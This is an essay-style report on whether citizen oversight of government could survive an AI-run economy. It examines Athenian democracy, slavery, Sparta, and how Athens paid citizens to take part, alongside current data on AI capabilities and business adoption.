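# Citizen oversight of government when citizens do no economic work: classical Athens and AI-run economies

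## The question and the Athenian system in outline

Citizen oversight of government is the power of ordinary people to find out what their rulers are doing, to judge it, and to change it or remove those responsible. Elections are its best-known form, but audits, juries and public inquiries serve the same purpose. People who ask what would happen to such oversight if citizens did no economic work often point to classical Athens. The male citizens of this Greek city-state governed themselves for most of the period from 508 to 322 BCE, while a large population of slaves and foreigners worked among them.

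Governments have always needed the people they govern to produce taxable wealth, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. This gives rulers a reason to keep people content, or at least to listen when they refuse. Modern governments still depend heavily on taxing work. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the UK. In an AI-run economy, AI systems and robots would do practically all the work that has market value. Revenue would come from whoever owned the machines, and automated weapons and police could replace most soldiers. Citizens might keep every legal right they now have, but what would keep the government answerable to them?

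In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit control over institutions, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because institutions need their labour and thought. They expect the vote to weaken as the need for human labour disappears, and they argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. This prediction is based on incentives, not observation. No society has yet run without human work, so partial cases such as Athens are of interest.

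### Real and nominal oversight

Oversight requires more than a right to vote yes or no. The overseers must be informed, which means they can find out what an official did and understand it well enough to tell good conduct from bad. They must be motivated, because checking accounts is dull and most people would rather do something else. They must also be effective, which means their verdict changes what happens next. Oversight is nominal when it exists formally but the overseers lack the information, the motive or the power to change anything.

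A city might let an AI system run its waterworks and require a citizens' committee to approve the yearly accounts. If the members can call for the meter readings, have a month and their own engineer to check them, are paid for their time, and can block the operator's budget, they will probably catch a padded bill. But the accounts might instead arrive as 40,000 pages on the morning of the vote, with members giving up an unpaid day to attend and last year's budget carrying over if they refuse. The committee would then oversee nothing, even though it would have the same title and vote and the minutes would still record its approval.

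The three requirements can fail separately, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Paying the members makes up for the lost day but does not help them read 40,000 pages. The Athenian system is worth examining part by part because it had separate ways of getting citizens to attend, teaching them public business and enforcing their verdicts, and some of these may carry over to an AI-run economy better than others.

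### Athens from 508 to 322 BCE

Historians usually date the democracy from 508 BCE, when the politician Cleisthenes regrouped the citizens into ten tribes, each a mixture of people from the coast, the inland districts and the city. It ended in 322 BCE, after Macedon defeated Athens and imposed a property requirement that stripped more than half the citizens of their political rights. Oligarchs seized power in 411 and 404, and lost it within about a year each time. Most of the detailed evidence dates from the fourth century, especially the courtroom speeches and the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a handbook that Aristotle or one of his pupils wrote in the 330s and 320s. Descriptions of the Athenian system are therefore mostly about its last eighty years.

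Citizenship depended on descent. From 451 BCE a man needed two Athenian parents, and when he turned eighteen the members of his deme (his village or city district) voted on whether to enter him in its register. Women of citizen families passed citizenship on and could hold priesthoods, but they could not vote or sit on a jury. Resident foreigners (metics) paid a special poll tax and fought in the city's forces, but a metic family could live in Athens for generations without gaining a vote. Slaves had no political rights and very little legal protection.

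| Group | Rough number, fourth century BCE | Political rights |
|---|---|---|
| Adult male citizens | 30,000 | Assembly; from age thirty also juries, the Council and other offices |
| Women and children of citizen families | 70,000 to 90,000 | None, though sons gained them at adulthood |
| Resident foreigners and their families | 20,000 to 40,000 | None |
| Slaves | 50,000 to 150,000, perhaps more | None |

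Historians estimate these figures from army strengths, grain supplies and similar evidence. An official count near the end of the century gave 21,000 citizens, 10,000 resident foreigners and 400,000 slaves, but few historians believe the last figure. In the 430s, before plague and a long war with Sparta, there may have been twice as many citizens as in the table. The demos was the body of adult male citizens, and in particular the ordinary majority among them. Using the middle of the ranges, it made up roughly one person in eight, so "the people" who ruled Athens were a small minority of its population.

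The demos voted in the Assembly, which met on a hillside near the marketplace about 40 times a year in the later fourth century. Any citizen could attend and speak, and several thousand usually came. They decided on war, treaties, spending and honours, mostly by show of hands.

A crowd of that size cannot prepare its own agenda, so the Council of 500 did this and also supervised the city's daily administration. The Athenians chose a new Council by lot every year, with fifty men from each tribe, and nobody could serve more than twice in a lifetime. Each tribe's fifty took a turn as a standing committee for about five weeks and drew lots every day to choose a new chairman from among themselves. The chairman held the state seal and the keys to the treasuries for that one night and day.

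The people's courts gave citizens their strongest control over the powerful. Each year the Athenians drew a pool of 6,000 citizens aged thirty or over, who swore an oath to judge by the laws. From this pool they formed juries of 201 for small private suits, 401 for larger ones and 501 for public prosecutions, and they combined panels into juries of up to 2,501 for the most serious political trials. The courts sat on somewhere between 175 and 225 days a year. By the later fourth century, a man who wanted to serve came at dawn with a small plate bearing his name. Officials slotted the plates in rows into a stone allotment machine, then released black and white balls one at a time to determine which rows would serve that day. Another draw assigned each juror to a court, so a litigant had no way of knowing whom to bribe.

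No professional judge directed the jurors. They listened to speeches timed by a water clock, then voted immediately by secret ballot without conferring, and no higher court could hear an appeal. Athens also had no public prosecutor, and any citizen could bring a public case, whether against a general or a neighbour. A jury could also annul a decree passed by the Assembly and punish the man who had proposed it.

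Athens also had several hundred officials. Most served on boards of ten for a single year, and their accounts and conduct were examined when they left office (the *euthynai*). The Athenians filled most of these posts by lot too. Greek writers considered the lot democratic and election oligarchic, since voters tend to pick men who are already rich or well known. The Athenians kept election for work in which incompetence could lose a war or empty the treasury, so they elected their ten generals and, later, some of their chief financial officers. Slaves owned by the state (*demosioi*) did much of the skilled clerical work.

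Most citizens worked for a living and lost a day's work when they served in court, so the city paid them for their time. This public pay, or misthos, began in the mid-fifth century, when the statesman Pericles proposed it for jurors. The city later extended it to the Council and, some time after democracy was restored in 403, to attendance at the Assembly. In the late fifth century, a craftsman earned about a drachma, or six obols, a day, and a juror received three obols. A talent was 6,000 drachmas, very roughly twenty years of a craftsman's wages.

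Athens depended on its citizens to fight, which limits every comparison with an AI-run economy. The men who voted also fought in its infantry and supplied many of the rowers for its warships, so any rulers they had could not do without them. Athens can therefore show how a large body of amateurs informed itself, stayed interested and punished officials, but the Athenian case alone cannot show that such arrangements would last once citizens were no longer needed.

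### How near an AI-run economy is

AI systems can already do much expert work, but businesses have so far handed over little of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

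The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human timings were wrong by as much as individual testers differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

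Jobs, however, usually include work that no program can mark right or wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, that its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met its standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Both organisations do unusual work, so these results are weak evidence about bookkeeping or customer service, but they do count against taking 27 hours to mean that a model can replace anyone for three days.

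Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary with who is surveyed. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau estimate that 25.0% of establishments use AI, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use it. Part of the gap is probably due to size, because the Census figure includes many very small workplaces, where adoption has slowed. Use can also be light, and the executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

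The surveys agree much better on jobs. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives saw no effect from AI on employment at their firms over the past three years. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, in which 95.7% of businesses reported no change in employment from AI, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by staff economists at the US Federal Reserve, also calls the labour-market effects small and somewhat mixed. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The US has around 160 million payroll jobs, though the count misses posts that employers left unfilled. The economy, and therefore the tax base, still depends on human work.

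Forecasters disagree widely about how long this will last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, arguing that automated AI research would compress years of progress into one (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives this kind of software feedback loop a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years and has a median date of 2040 for full automation (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026, a discussion hosted by Patel). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect rapid gains in capability, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly and will set the pace (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

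Much of the dispute is about tasks whose results can be checked. Patel thinks progress on these is nearly enough, since a laboratory can measure whether a new training recipe works. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Even if Patel is right about what AI could do by 2030, an AI-run economy would also need robots, electricity and firms willing to reorganise around the technology.

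### Six parts of the problem

The Athenian system divides into six parts, and an AI-run economy would strain each differently. The first is money. Ordinary people could not have governed Athens without pay, and in an AI-run economy the funds would have to come from machine income. The second is motive. Thousands of Athenians served for reasons beyond the three obols they were paid, and people without jobs may or may not do the same.

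Knowledge is harder to buy. Athenians learned public business partly by taking turns at it and perhaps partly from their other work. They also depended on experts, and they kept some of the most useful ones enslaved, without political rights. A government that runs on AI would depend on its experts far more heavily. Sanctions covered what happened to an official who stole or failed, from the audit of his accounts to a trial in which he could be sentenced to death. The last part is force, meaning what citizens could do if the people in charge ignored the vote.

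## Did Athenian citizens live without working?

Most Athenian citizens worked for a living, chiefly on farms and in workshops, and fitted politics around their work. People who compare Athens with an AI-run economy often assume instead that slaves did the work and left the citizens free to govern. If that were right, Athens would be an example of self-government by people with no economic role, and a modern state could copy it with machines in place of slaves.

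### Where the idea comes from

Critics of the democracy were the first to call its citizens idle. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, from the early fourth century BCE, Socrates says he has heard that Pericles made the Athenians "idle, cowardly, talkative, and avaricious" by introducing public pay (W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation). Callicles, who is arguing with him, replies that Socrates must have heard this from people with battered ears, meaning Athenians who took up boxing because they admired Sparta. So even in the dialogue the charge is partisan gossip, and it blames public pay rather than slavery for the idleness.

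Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, staged in 422 BCE, makes fun of jurors. Its chorus of old jurors sets out for court before dawn, and one juror's son asks how the family will eat if the court does not sit that day. The father has no good answer. The scene only makes sense if the audience knew jurors who needed their jury pay.

Aristotle makes the link with machines in the *Politics*, where he describes a slave as a living tool and imagines a shuttle that weaves and a plectrum that plays the lyre by themselves. If such tools existed, he writes, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". Writers on automation often cite the passage. Humm (2026), in *Building The New Equilibrium Economy*, uses it to ask what happens to a society built on wage labour when wage labour loses its importance, and suggests that Aristotle cared more about the social consequences of such machines than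 about whether anyone could build them. This reading seems generous, because Aristotle was defining what a slave is and went on to argue that some people are slaves by nature. He did not discuss what citizens in general would do with the time, though a little later he mentions that men rich enough to have a steward run the household are free for philosophy or politics.

The Greeks may have found it easy to compare slaves with machines. *Did Greeks Believe Their Robots* argues that Athenians found automata plausible because they already had slaves as a model for what a robot might do.

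In a 2012 Technology Review interview, *When Machines Do Your Job*, the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee described a modern version of this idea, "digital Athens", a phrase he credited to his colleague Erik Brynjolfsson. McAfee said that Athenian citizens "had lives of leisure", largely because they had slaves, and that a highly automated economy could give people the same freedom without enslaving anyone. He did not see this happening at the time, because the best-paid people were working longer hours and he thought too much of the leisure elsewhere was really unemployment.

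In the mid-twentieth century, enthusiasts for automation expected machines to replace the craftsmen, enslaved people and subordinated women whose work had supported Athens. Kennerly (2026) traces this hope from that period onward in *Automated Athens*. However, many Athenian craftsmen were citizens. The Adam Smith Institute's *The new slave economy* similarly attributes the art and philosophy of Greece to people who did not need to farm, mine or keep house.

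The idea that Athenian citizens lived without working may have lasted so long partly because it suits very different politics. Saxonhouse (2026), in *Beyond the Modern Myths of Ancient Athens*, calls both the admirers and the enemies of Athenian democracy "mythmakers" who present a stylised Athens to support their own views. The democracy's enemies saw the idle citizen as part of a mob living at public expense, while optimists about automation see him as a free man with time for public life.

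### Who did the work

In book four of the *Politics*, Aristotle describes the common people mostly by their jobs, naming farmers, craftsmen, traders, seafarers and day-labourers. He cites Athens as a city with many warship crews. When Greek philosophers said that citizens should be free of farming and trade, they were designing ideal cities.

Modern historians disagree mainly about how much help the citizens had. A. H. M. Jones, a British historian of the mid-twentieth century, thought that most had none. He put the total number of slaves at only 20,000 to 30,000 and wrote that "in agriculture, we hear little of slaves". *Population Size 2* (Akrigg 2019), a study of the non-citizens of Athens, sets out one of Jones's main arguments, which starts from a speech by Demosthenes. The orator accused two men collecting overdue war tax of seizing people's servant girls, if they had any. Jones estimated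 that about 6,000 of 21,000 citizens paid this tax. He reasoned that if some of those 6,000 had no servant, then probably fewer than a quarter of all citizens had one.

Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *Peasant-Citizen and Slave*, also put free labour at the centre of Athenian society. She saw the typical citizen as a legally and politically independent peasant, and thought this independence explained much of what was unusual about Athens. Her argument allows for a large slave population. Akrigg notes that she thought few slaves would have worked on farms even if Athens had 115,000 of them. That figure is A. W. Gomme's estimate for 431 BCE, one of the highest by a modern historian.

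On farm slavery, Wood was arguing against G. E. M. de Ste. Croix, a Marxist historian who thought it much more important than she did. He had pointed out that Athenian writers often take farm slaves for granted, as if everyone in the audience knew some. The two also disagreed about a passage in which the historian Thucydides reports that more than 20,000 slaves escaped after the Spartans built a fort in Athenian territory in 413 BCE. De Ste. Croix observed that slaves who worked in the fields had better chances to run. Wood scorned this argument and stressed that rural slaves also included miners, servants and village craftsmen. Akrigg sides with de Ste. Croix, partly because Thucydides mentions the runaways together with lost flocks and plough animals. Akrigg does not trust the number, because nobody was in a position to count the runaways.

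However, de Ste. Croix's larger claim was that the propertied class lived mainly off unfree labour. He accepted that free peasants and craftsmen together produced more than slaves did. Athens could therefore be a slave society in his sense even if most of its citizens worked hard all year.

Akrigg does not believe the ancient totals either, but he shows that Jones's figure is too low by adding up the jobs that slaves are likely to have done around 431 BCE:

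- About 200 warships, each with a crew of about 200, were at sea in a major war. If slaves made up a third of the crews, that is roughly 13,000 men.
- Heavy infantrymen took attendants on campaign, most of them slaves. Even on a sceptical view of how many soldiers had one, there were at least 5,000 or 6,000.
- The silver mines and the state employed around 12,000 more.

These jobs alone account for about 30,000 men, the top of Jones's range. That count leaves out all enslaved women and children, and any man whose owner kept him at home because his skills were too valuable to risk.

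Even if Athens had many slaves, citizens could still have done most of the farm work. Akrigg reports Robin Osborne's estimate of how many people were needed for the grain harvest in the fourth century. The farms of about 25,000 ordinary citizens needed about 35,000 harvesters, or 1.4 per farm, so a farmer could manage with the help of his wife, a grown son or one slave. The estates of the richest two or three thousand citizens needed another 15,000 people, at least five per estate, and so relied on workers from outside the family. The estimate depends on assumptions about who owned the land, but it probably does not understate how much help an ordinary farm needed, because harvest was one of the busiest times of the year.

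Michael Jameson made the best case that ordinary farmers used slaves. He argued that as the population grew and the land did not, farmers had to put more labour into each plot, and owning a slave let them do this without giving up their time for public life. Akrigg disagrees with Wood and finds this argument persuasive, but notes that slaves were expensive. A price of 180 drachmas equalled 360 days' wages for a labourer earning three obols a day. In a speech by Lysias, a disabled craftsman says that he can barely manage his trade and cannot yet get anyone to take it over. The speech may be a literary exercise, but its author evidently thought it plausible that a poor citizen would hope to buy a slave and have to keep working in the meantime.

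Some historians now also doubt that slaves and citizens did different kinds of work. One group carving columns for the Erechtheion, a temple on the Acropolis, consisted of two citizens, two resident foreigners and two slaves. Almost everyone on the site earned a drachma a day, though owners probably took their slaves' wages. Elsewhere in the city, some slaves lived and worked on their own and paid their owners a regular sum. An anonymous critic of the democracy complained that you could not hit a slave in the street, because ordinary citizens dressed no better than slaves and you might hit a citizen by mistake.

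Citizens worked for wages too, but they were often ashamed of it. A man named Euxitheus had to defend his citizenship in court, partly because his mother had sold ribbons and worked as a wet-nurse. He answered that poverty forces free people to do many servile jobs. Most surviving Athenian literature is by well-off men who took little interest in hired work, so it was probably more common than their writing suggests. The law still treated citizens and slaves very differently, even when they did similar work. Courts, for instance, accepted a slave's testimony only if it was given under torture.

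### What public pay was for

Even historians who believe that slave-owning was widespread do not think it made ordinary Athenians men of leisure. Akrigg takes this point from Nick Fisher's work on Greek slavery and adds that it is now hard to find anyone who seriously believes that ordinary Athenians lived this way. These historians also do not think that the modest payments for juries, offices and military service freed people from hard manual work.

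An old man with other support could get by on jury pay, but a man with a family needed his farm or his trade. Akrigg cites M. M. Markle's estimate that very basic food for a family of four cost about two and a half obols a day, or roughly 152 drachmas a year. A man who managed to sit on a jury on 200 days of the year, at three obols a day, would have earned 100 drachmas, about two-thirds of the family's food bill. He would still have had to pay for clothes, fuel and perhaps rent. The true food bill may have been lower, because Markle's estimate of how much barley people ate was generous, but jurors were picked by an allotment machine, so no one could count on serving.

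Jury pay is easier to understand as compensation for some or all of what a man lost by leaving his work for the day. It was half a day's wage on the Erechtheion and perhaps closer to a full day's wage for other labourers, though the evidence for private wages is very thin. Aristotle understood pay in much the same way. He wrote that where the state cannot afford it, citizens who live by their labour attend the assembly only when they must. He also observed that oligarchies fine the rich for failing to serve as judges and do not pay the poor to serve, while democracies pay the poor and do not fine the rich.

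A labourer who was paid to sit in court would still go back to work when the courts were not sitting. Aristotle seems to suggest otherwise when he says that the common people, once they are paid, have more leisure than anyone, because the rich have their property to look after. But he disliked this kind of democracy, and he was explaining how the poor could outvote the rich by turning up. A labourer with no land to manage could take a paid day in court more easily than an estate owner could.

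Slavery did help the democracy function, but in more limited ways. It gave the rich, including many political leaders, free time and much of the income that the city taxed. Slaves in the silver mines also produced revenue for the state. A small farmer or craftsman who owned one slave had someone to carry on the work when he went into the city, and he could keep the slave's pay if they both rowed in the fleet. Women's unpaid work also freed men's time, probably in more households than slavery did. All this made it easier for citizens to take part in politics, but they still had to earn a living.

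### Sparta, where citizens did live on other people's work

The popular picture of Athens as a city whose citizens did not work fits Sparta better. Spartan law barred full citizens from trades. The helots, a subject people who far outnumbered them, farmed the citizens' land and gave them part of the crop. Free people in the surrounding towns, who had no say in Spartan politics, did most of the craft work and trade. The citizens did no productive work. They trained, ate together and went to war, and they had to be ready to put down a helot revolt at any time.

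Every Spartan citizen had to belong to a dining group and contribute a fixed amount of food from his estate each month. Aristotle explains in the *Politics*, in the part the Ancient History Sourcebook reprints as *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution*, that a man who could not contribute lost his citizenship. The ban on trades left a Spartan who lost his farm with no lawful way to earn his dues, whereas an Athenian in the same position could take up a craft or work for hire and still vote.

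Aristotle blamed Sparta's property laws for the number of men who ended up in this position. Spartans considered it shameful to sell inherited land but could give it away or leave it to anyone, and families gave large dowries. Over time the land passed to a few owners, and women came to hold nearly two-fifths of it. The state also rewarded men for having three or four sons, who then had to share whatever their father left.

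Sparta's citizen population collapsed. The historian Herodotus gives about 8,000 citizens for 480 BCE. Xenophon, who knew Sparta well, counted about 700 at the battle of Leuctra in 371 BCE, of whom some 400 died. Historians infer from his account that Sparta had perhaps 1,200 to 1,500 citizens before the battle. Aristotle, writing a generation or so later, says the number had fallen below 1,000, in a country he thought could support 30,000 infantry and 1,500 cavalry. He also mentions a tradition that there had once been 10,000, but does not vouch for it. An earthquake in the 460s and losses in battle account for part of the decline, and nobody knows exactly how many men lost their rights over unpaid dues. Aristotle was certain that the distribution of property had ruined the city, which had too few men to recover from its defeat at Leuctra.

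Aristotle preferred Crete's common meals to Sparta's. Crete fed men, women and children from public land and the produce of subject farmers, so poor men had no dues to pay. But this guaranteed support did not give people control of the government. A few families supplied all the chief magistrates, and the assembly could only approve what the leaders had already decided.

Free time did not give Spartan citizens close control of their government. They chose five powerful overseers, the ephors, from the whole citizen body, but Aristotle complained that these were often poor men who were open to bribes. Members of the council of elders served for life, and he thought they were not properly accountable, although many were known to have taken bribes.

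### What kind of precedent Athens is

Athens is a precedent for paying ordinary people to govern. It drew thousands of working men into its courts, councils and assemblies by making up some of what they lost by attending. Some modern appeals to Athens rely only on this precedent and do not require citizens to live without working. In *The classical key to the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas), for example, the philosopher John Tasioulas recommends direct participation and selection by lot as protection against the power of technology companies.

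We can learn much less from Athens about a population that does no work at all. Most Athenians who took public pay also had a farm, a trade or at least their labour to fall back on, so they did not depend entirely on the state. In an AI-run economy, nobody would lose a day's wages by sitting on a jury, so jury pay would no longer be needed as compensation. It might instead be part of what people lived on, and whoever controlled it would then have a power over them that no Athenian paymaster had over a man with his own farm.

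## How Athens paid for mass participation

In the 330s and 320s BCE, Athens spent roughly 80 to 100 talents a year paying citizens to attend the Assembly, the people's courts and the Council. In a good year this was less than a tenth of the city's income. Ordinary citizens paid no regular tax on their earnings, so the city's income came from trade, silver, resident foreigners, the rich and, in the fifth century, subject cities.

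### Sources of revenue

In the fifth century, Athens's largest source of public income was tribute from its allies. When Athens took command of a Greek alliance against Persia in 478 BCE, most members promised to pay a fixed sum each year towards the fleet. Pritchard (2018), in *Public Finance and War in Ancient Greece*, puts these payments at 460 talents in total and notes that most cities paid what they had previously paid the Persians. The Athenians stopped members from leaving and turned the alliance into an empire. By 431, Athens had an income of about 1,000 talents a year, of which about 600 came from the empire in tribute and other income. In 425, short of money in the war with Sparta, the Athenians raised the tribute to 1,200 talents.

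Athens lost its empire when it lost the war in 404. It founded a new alliance in 378 and promised the members they would pay no tribute. Within five years it was asking them for "contributions", but a council of the allies had to approve these, and in the 340s they raised only about 60 talents a year.

The silver mines at Laurion, in southern Attica (the territory of Athens), were the city's best-known domestic asset. In 483 BC they yielded an unexpected surplus. Herodotus reports a proposal to share it out at ten drachmas a man, which would have taken about 50 talents for 30,000 citizens, but the Athenians spent the money on warships. Later the state auctioned leases to private operators and took a share of the silver they produced. *Athenian Taxation from the Pisistratids to Lycurgus 550-325 BC* (Fawcett 2006) puts this share at about 40 talents a year in the 320s, assuming that the mines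 produced 1,000 talents and the state took one twenty-fourth. Another estimate is that the mint used only 500 talents of silver in 330, so the mines may have produced closer to half of what Fawcett assumes.

Merchants paid a 2% tax on the value of goods entering or leaving the port of Piraeus. Athens had no tax office, so it auctioned the right to collect the tax. The winning bidder promised the city a fixed sum and kept whatever he collected above it. The orator Andocides says this contract sold for 30 talents in 402/1 and 36 talents the next year, when Athens was still recovering from defeat. A bid of 36 talents implies the bidder expected at least 1,800 talents' worth of trade.

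Fawcett thinks the yield had risen to between 200 and 300 talents by 328, which would require taxed trade worth 10,000 to 15,000 talents. Goods passing through Piraeus on their way elsewhere were taxed twice, and trade had certainly grown, but an increase that large is hard to believe on the evidence. Fawcett's total of about 425 talents for the city's taxes uses the top of this range, so it is probably too high.

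Resident foreigners paid a yearly poll tax of 12 drachmas for a man and 6 for a woman living independently. If there were 10,000 men, their tax raised about 20 talents a year. Revenue from court fees, fines and confiscations was less predictable. When the state seized and sold the property of a man named Diphilus, it raised 160 talents.

The rich had two further obligations. One was the property levy (*eisphora*), which the Assembly voted when it needed money, usually for a war. The levy of 428 raised 200 talents. In the fourth century the Athenians valued all taxable property at about 6,000 talents, and Fawcett thinks a typical levy took 1% or 2% of this (60 to 120 talents). From 378 they put taxpayers into groups. The three richest men in each paid their group's whole share at once and then recovered it from the others, so an expedition could sail without waiting for hundreds of individual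 payments.

The other obligation was the liturgy, a public service that a wealthy man paid for himself. He might train a chorus for a festival, which could cost as little as 300 drachmas, or command a warship for a year and pay about a talent for its running costs, excluding the crew's wages. Fawcett cites an estimate by the historian Vincent Gabrielsen that liturgies cost the rich 77 to 87 talents a year. This is nearly as much as the city paid citizens to take part in politics, though it does not appear in figures for public revenue.

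*A predatory democracy?* (1994), an essay in economic history, explains the system as the result of bargaining. It argues that politicians needed the support of the poor majority and so tended to raise as much revenue as they could, while the bargaining power of the rich helps to account for changes in how the city taxed wealth. The theory fits the levies well. It also draws attention to the fact that the poor majority voted on levies they did not pay, which complicates any simple link between taxation and political rights.

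### Who controlled the spending

The Assembly decided what the city spent, sometimes in great detail. In the 460s, for example, it decreed what fees the priests and priestesses of the mystery cult at Eleusis could charge new initiates and how much sacred money they could spend (Pritchard 2018, *Les dépenses publiques dans l’Athènes démocratique*). Before the expedition to Sicily in 415, it voted on the size of the force and its budget, and it voted again when the generals needed more.

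The Council managed public money from day to day. It met on at least 275 days a year, and a contemporary critic of the democracy listed finance among the Council's most regular business. Officials auctioned tax contracts and mining leases in front of the Council, which recorded what each buyer owed. The buyers paid a board of receivers in the council chamber. The receivers distributed the money among other boards, such as those that ran the festivals and the dockyards, and the Council checked that these boards spent it only on what the Assembly had approved.

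Only the Council saw all the accounts. The Assembly could debate only matters the Council had put on its agenda, so councillors who saw a shortage coming could warn the voters and propose a remedy. Politicians also had to know the figures. Aristotle and Xenophon both put public finance first among the subjects a political speaker should master, and a rival could always ask where the money for a proposal would come from.

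Pritchard concludes that the voters had a fairly accurate idea of what their decisions cost. Lisa Kallet-Marx, another historian of Athenian finance, is less confident. Pritchard is probably right about large and familiar items such as a month's pay for a fleet, which voters heard about year after year. Most of them must have relied on the speakers for the cost of anything unusual.

### The cost in the 330s and 320s

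The *Constitution of the Athenians* records the rates of pay. *Misthos for Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens?* (Hansen 2014) quotes them and estimates the cost at about 45 talents for the Assembly, 22 to 37 for the courts and probably 15 for the Council. The table shows the calculation behind these figures and converts them into days of service, assuming 30,000 citizens.

| Body | Men present | Days a year | Obols a day | Talents a year | Days per citizen |
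|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, ordinary meetings | 6,000 | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Assembly, principal meetings | 6,000 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| People's courts | 1,500 to 2,000 | 175 to 225 | 3 | 22 to 37 | 9 to 15 |
| Council of 500 | about 380 | 275 | 5 | about 15 | 3 to 4 |
| Total | | | | 82 to 97 | 20 to 27 |

The pay rates are more certain than the attendance figures. The city may have paid only the first 6,000 men to arrive at an Assembly meeting, a number that was also the quorum for certain decisions. *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens* (2021) calculates that the Assembly would have cost 100.5 talents instead of 45 if the city paid everyone and the enlarged meeting place was full. The number of jurors on a typical day is a guess. Full attendance at the Council would have cost about 19 talents, so Hansen's figure of 15 makes sense only if about a quarter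 of the members were absent, and the table uses that attendance rate. The table also includes half a talent for the extra obol a day that members received while their tribe's fifty served as the standing committee.

An average of 20 to 27 days a year is about a month of working days for each adult male citizen. The Assembly usually finished in half a day, so counting its meetings as half-days would lower the average by four days. Including military service, village meetings and the work of several hundred officials, which the table leaves out, would raise it. If there were 21,000 citizens, as in the official count, the average would be about 29 to 38 days.

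Few men can have served close to the average number of days. About 40% of adult citizens were under thirty, too young for juries or the Council. If older men attended the Assembly as often as younger men, they would have averaged roughly 28 to 39 days. The 6,000 men in the year's jury pool would have spent 44 to 75 days each in court alone. A farmer living a day's walk from the city might have taken no part in most years.

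Divided equally among citizens, the money came to only 16 to 20 drachmas each per year, little more than a tenth of Markle's figure for a family of four's basic food. Athens could pay so many people because it paid each of them for only a small part of the year.

### Participation, festivals and war

Pritchard estimates what the city spent on government in three different decades. His figures include officials, secretaries and public slaves, so they are higher than the total in the table above. He rounds the cost in the 420s to 150 talents in *Athenian Democracy at War*. This table separates citizens' pay in the three large bodies from other government costs, and adds his figures for festivals and war.

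| Talents a year | 420s | 370s | 330s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors, Council and Assembly | 63 | 58 | 86 |
| Officials, secretaries, public slaves and honorary crowns | 94 | 40 | 42 |
| Festivals, including private spending | about 100 | about 100 | no estimate |
| Armed forces | 1,485 | 522 | no estimate |

The cost of government fell by more than a third between the 420s and the 370s, but nearly all the saving was on administration. Spending on the three large bodies fell only slightly, then rose well above its fifth-century level. Historians dispute whether most fourth-century officials received regular pay. If Hansen is right that they did not, the second row should be lower for the later decades.

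August Böckh, a German scholar who wrote the first full study of Athenian public finance in 1817, accused the Athenians of wasting money on festivals while their armed forces declined. He relied partly on a speech of 352/1 in which Demosthenes complained that the two greatest festivals cost more than any naval expedition. Plutarch, writing more than four centuries after Demosthenes, claimed that Athens had spent more on staging tragedies than on defending its freedom. Some modern historians reached similar conclusions after studying the cost of the City Dionysia, the festival at which the tragedies competed. Peter Wilson, whose estimate Pritchard considers the most reliable, calculated that each City Dionysia cost nearly 29 talents, and he thought the ancient claims about spending on the theatre were entirely justified. Military historians thought war must have cost far more, but few had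 tried to work out the total.

Pritchard calculates that war cost five times as much as festivals in the 370s and about fifteen times as much in the 420s. To estimate festival spending, he adds Wilson's figure to his own for the Great Panathenaea, a festival of Athena held every four years, which averaged about six talents a year. He then compares the sacrifices, processions and contests at these two festivals with those at the others, and judges that the two accounted for 35% of all festival spending, which gives a total of about 100 talents. He points out that the money spent on the two festivals would have kept thirty warships at sea for only a little over a month, and an expedition in Demosthenes' day probably lasted six months.

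The figures for war are rougher than their precision suggests. For the 420s, Pritchard adds up the available tribute, other income, levies and loans, and assumes that the armed forces spent it all. For the 370s, he has to estimate the cost of ships, cavalry and campaigns one by one. Even so, Böckh could be right only if the festivals cost several times Pritchard's estimate, which already includes what the rich spent on them privately.

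Pritchard also argues that the sums show what the Athenians cared about most, since they voted separately on each activity and could have moved money from one to another. This is less convincing, because war was expensive whatever people thought of it. At the usual fifth-century wage of a drachma a day, one warship's crew cost a talent a month. All the public pay in the first table would have covered the crews of only ten to twelve ships for an eight-month season. Defence spending also depended partly on what the city's enemies did.

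### Did democracy depend on the empire?

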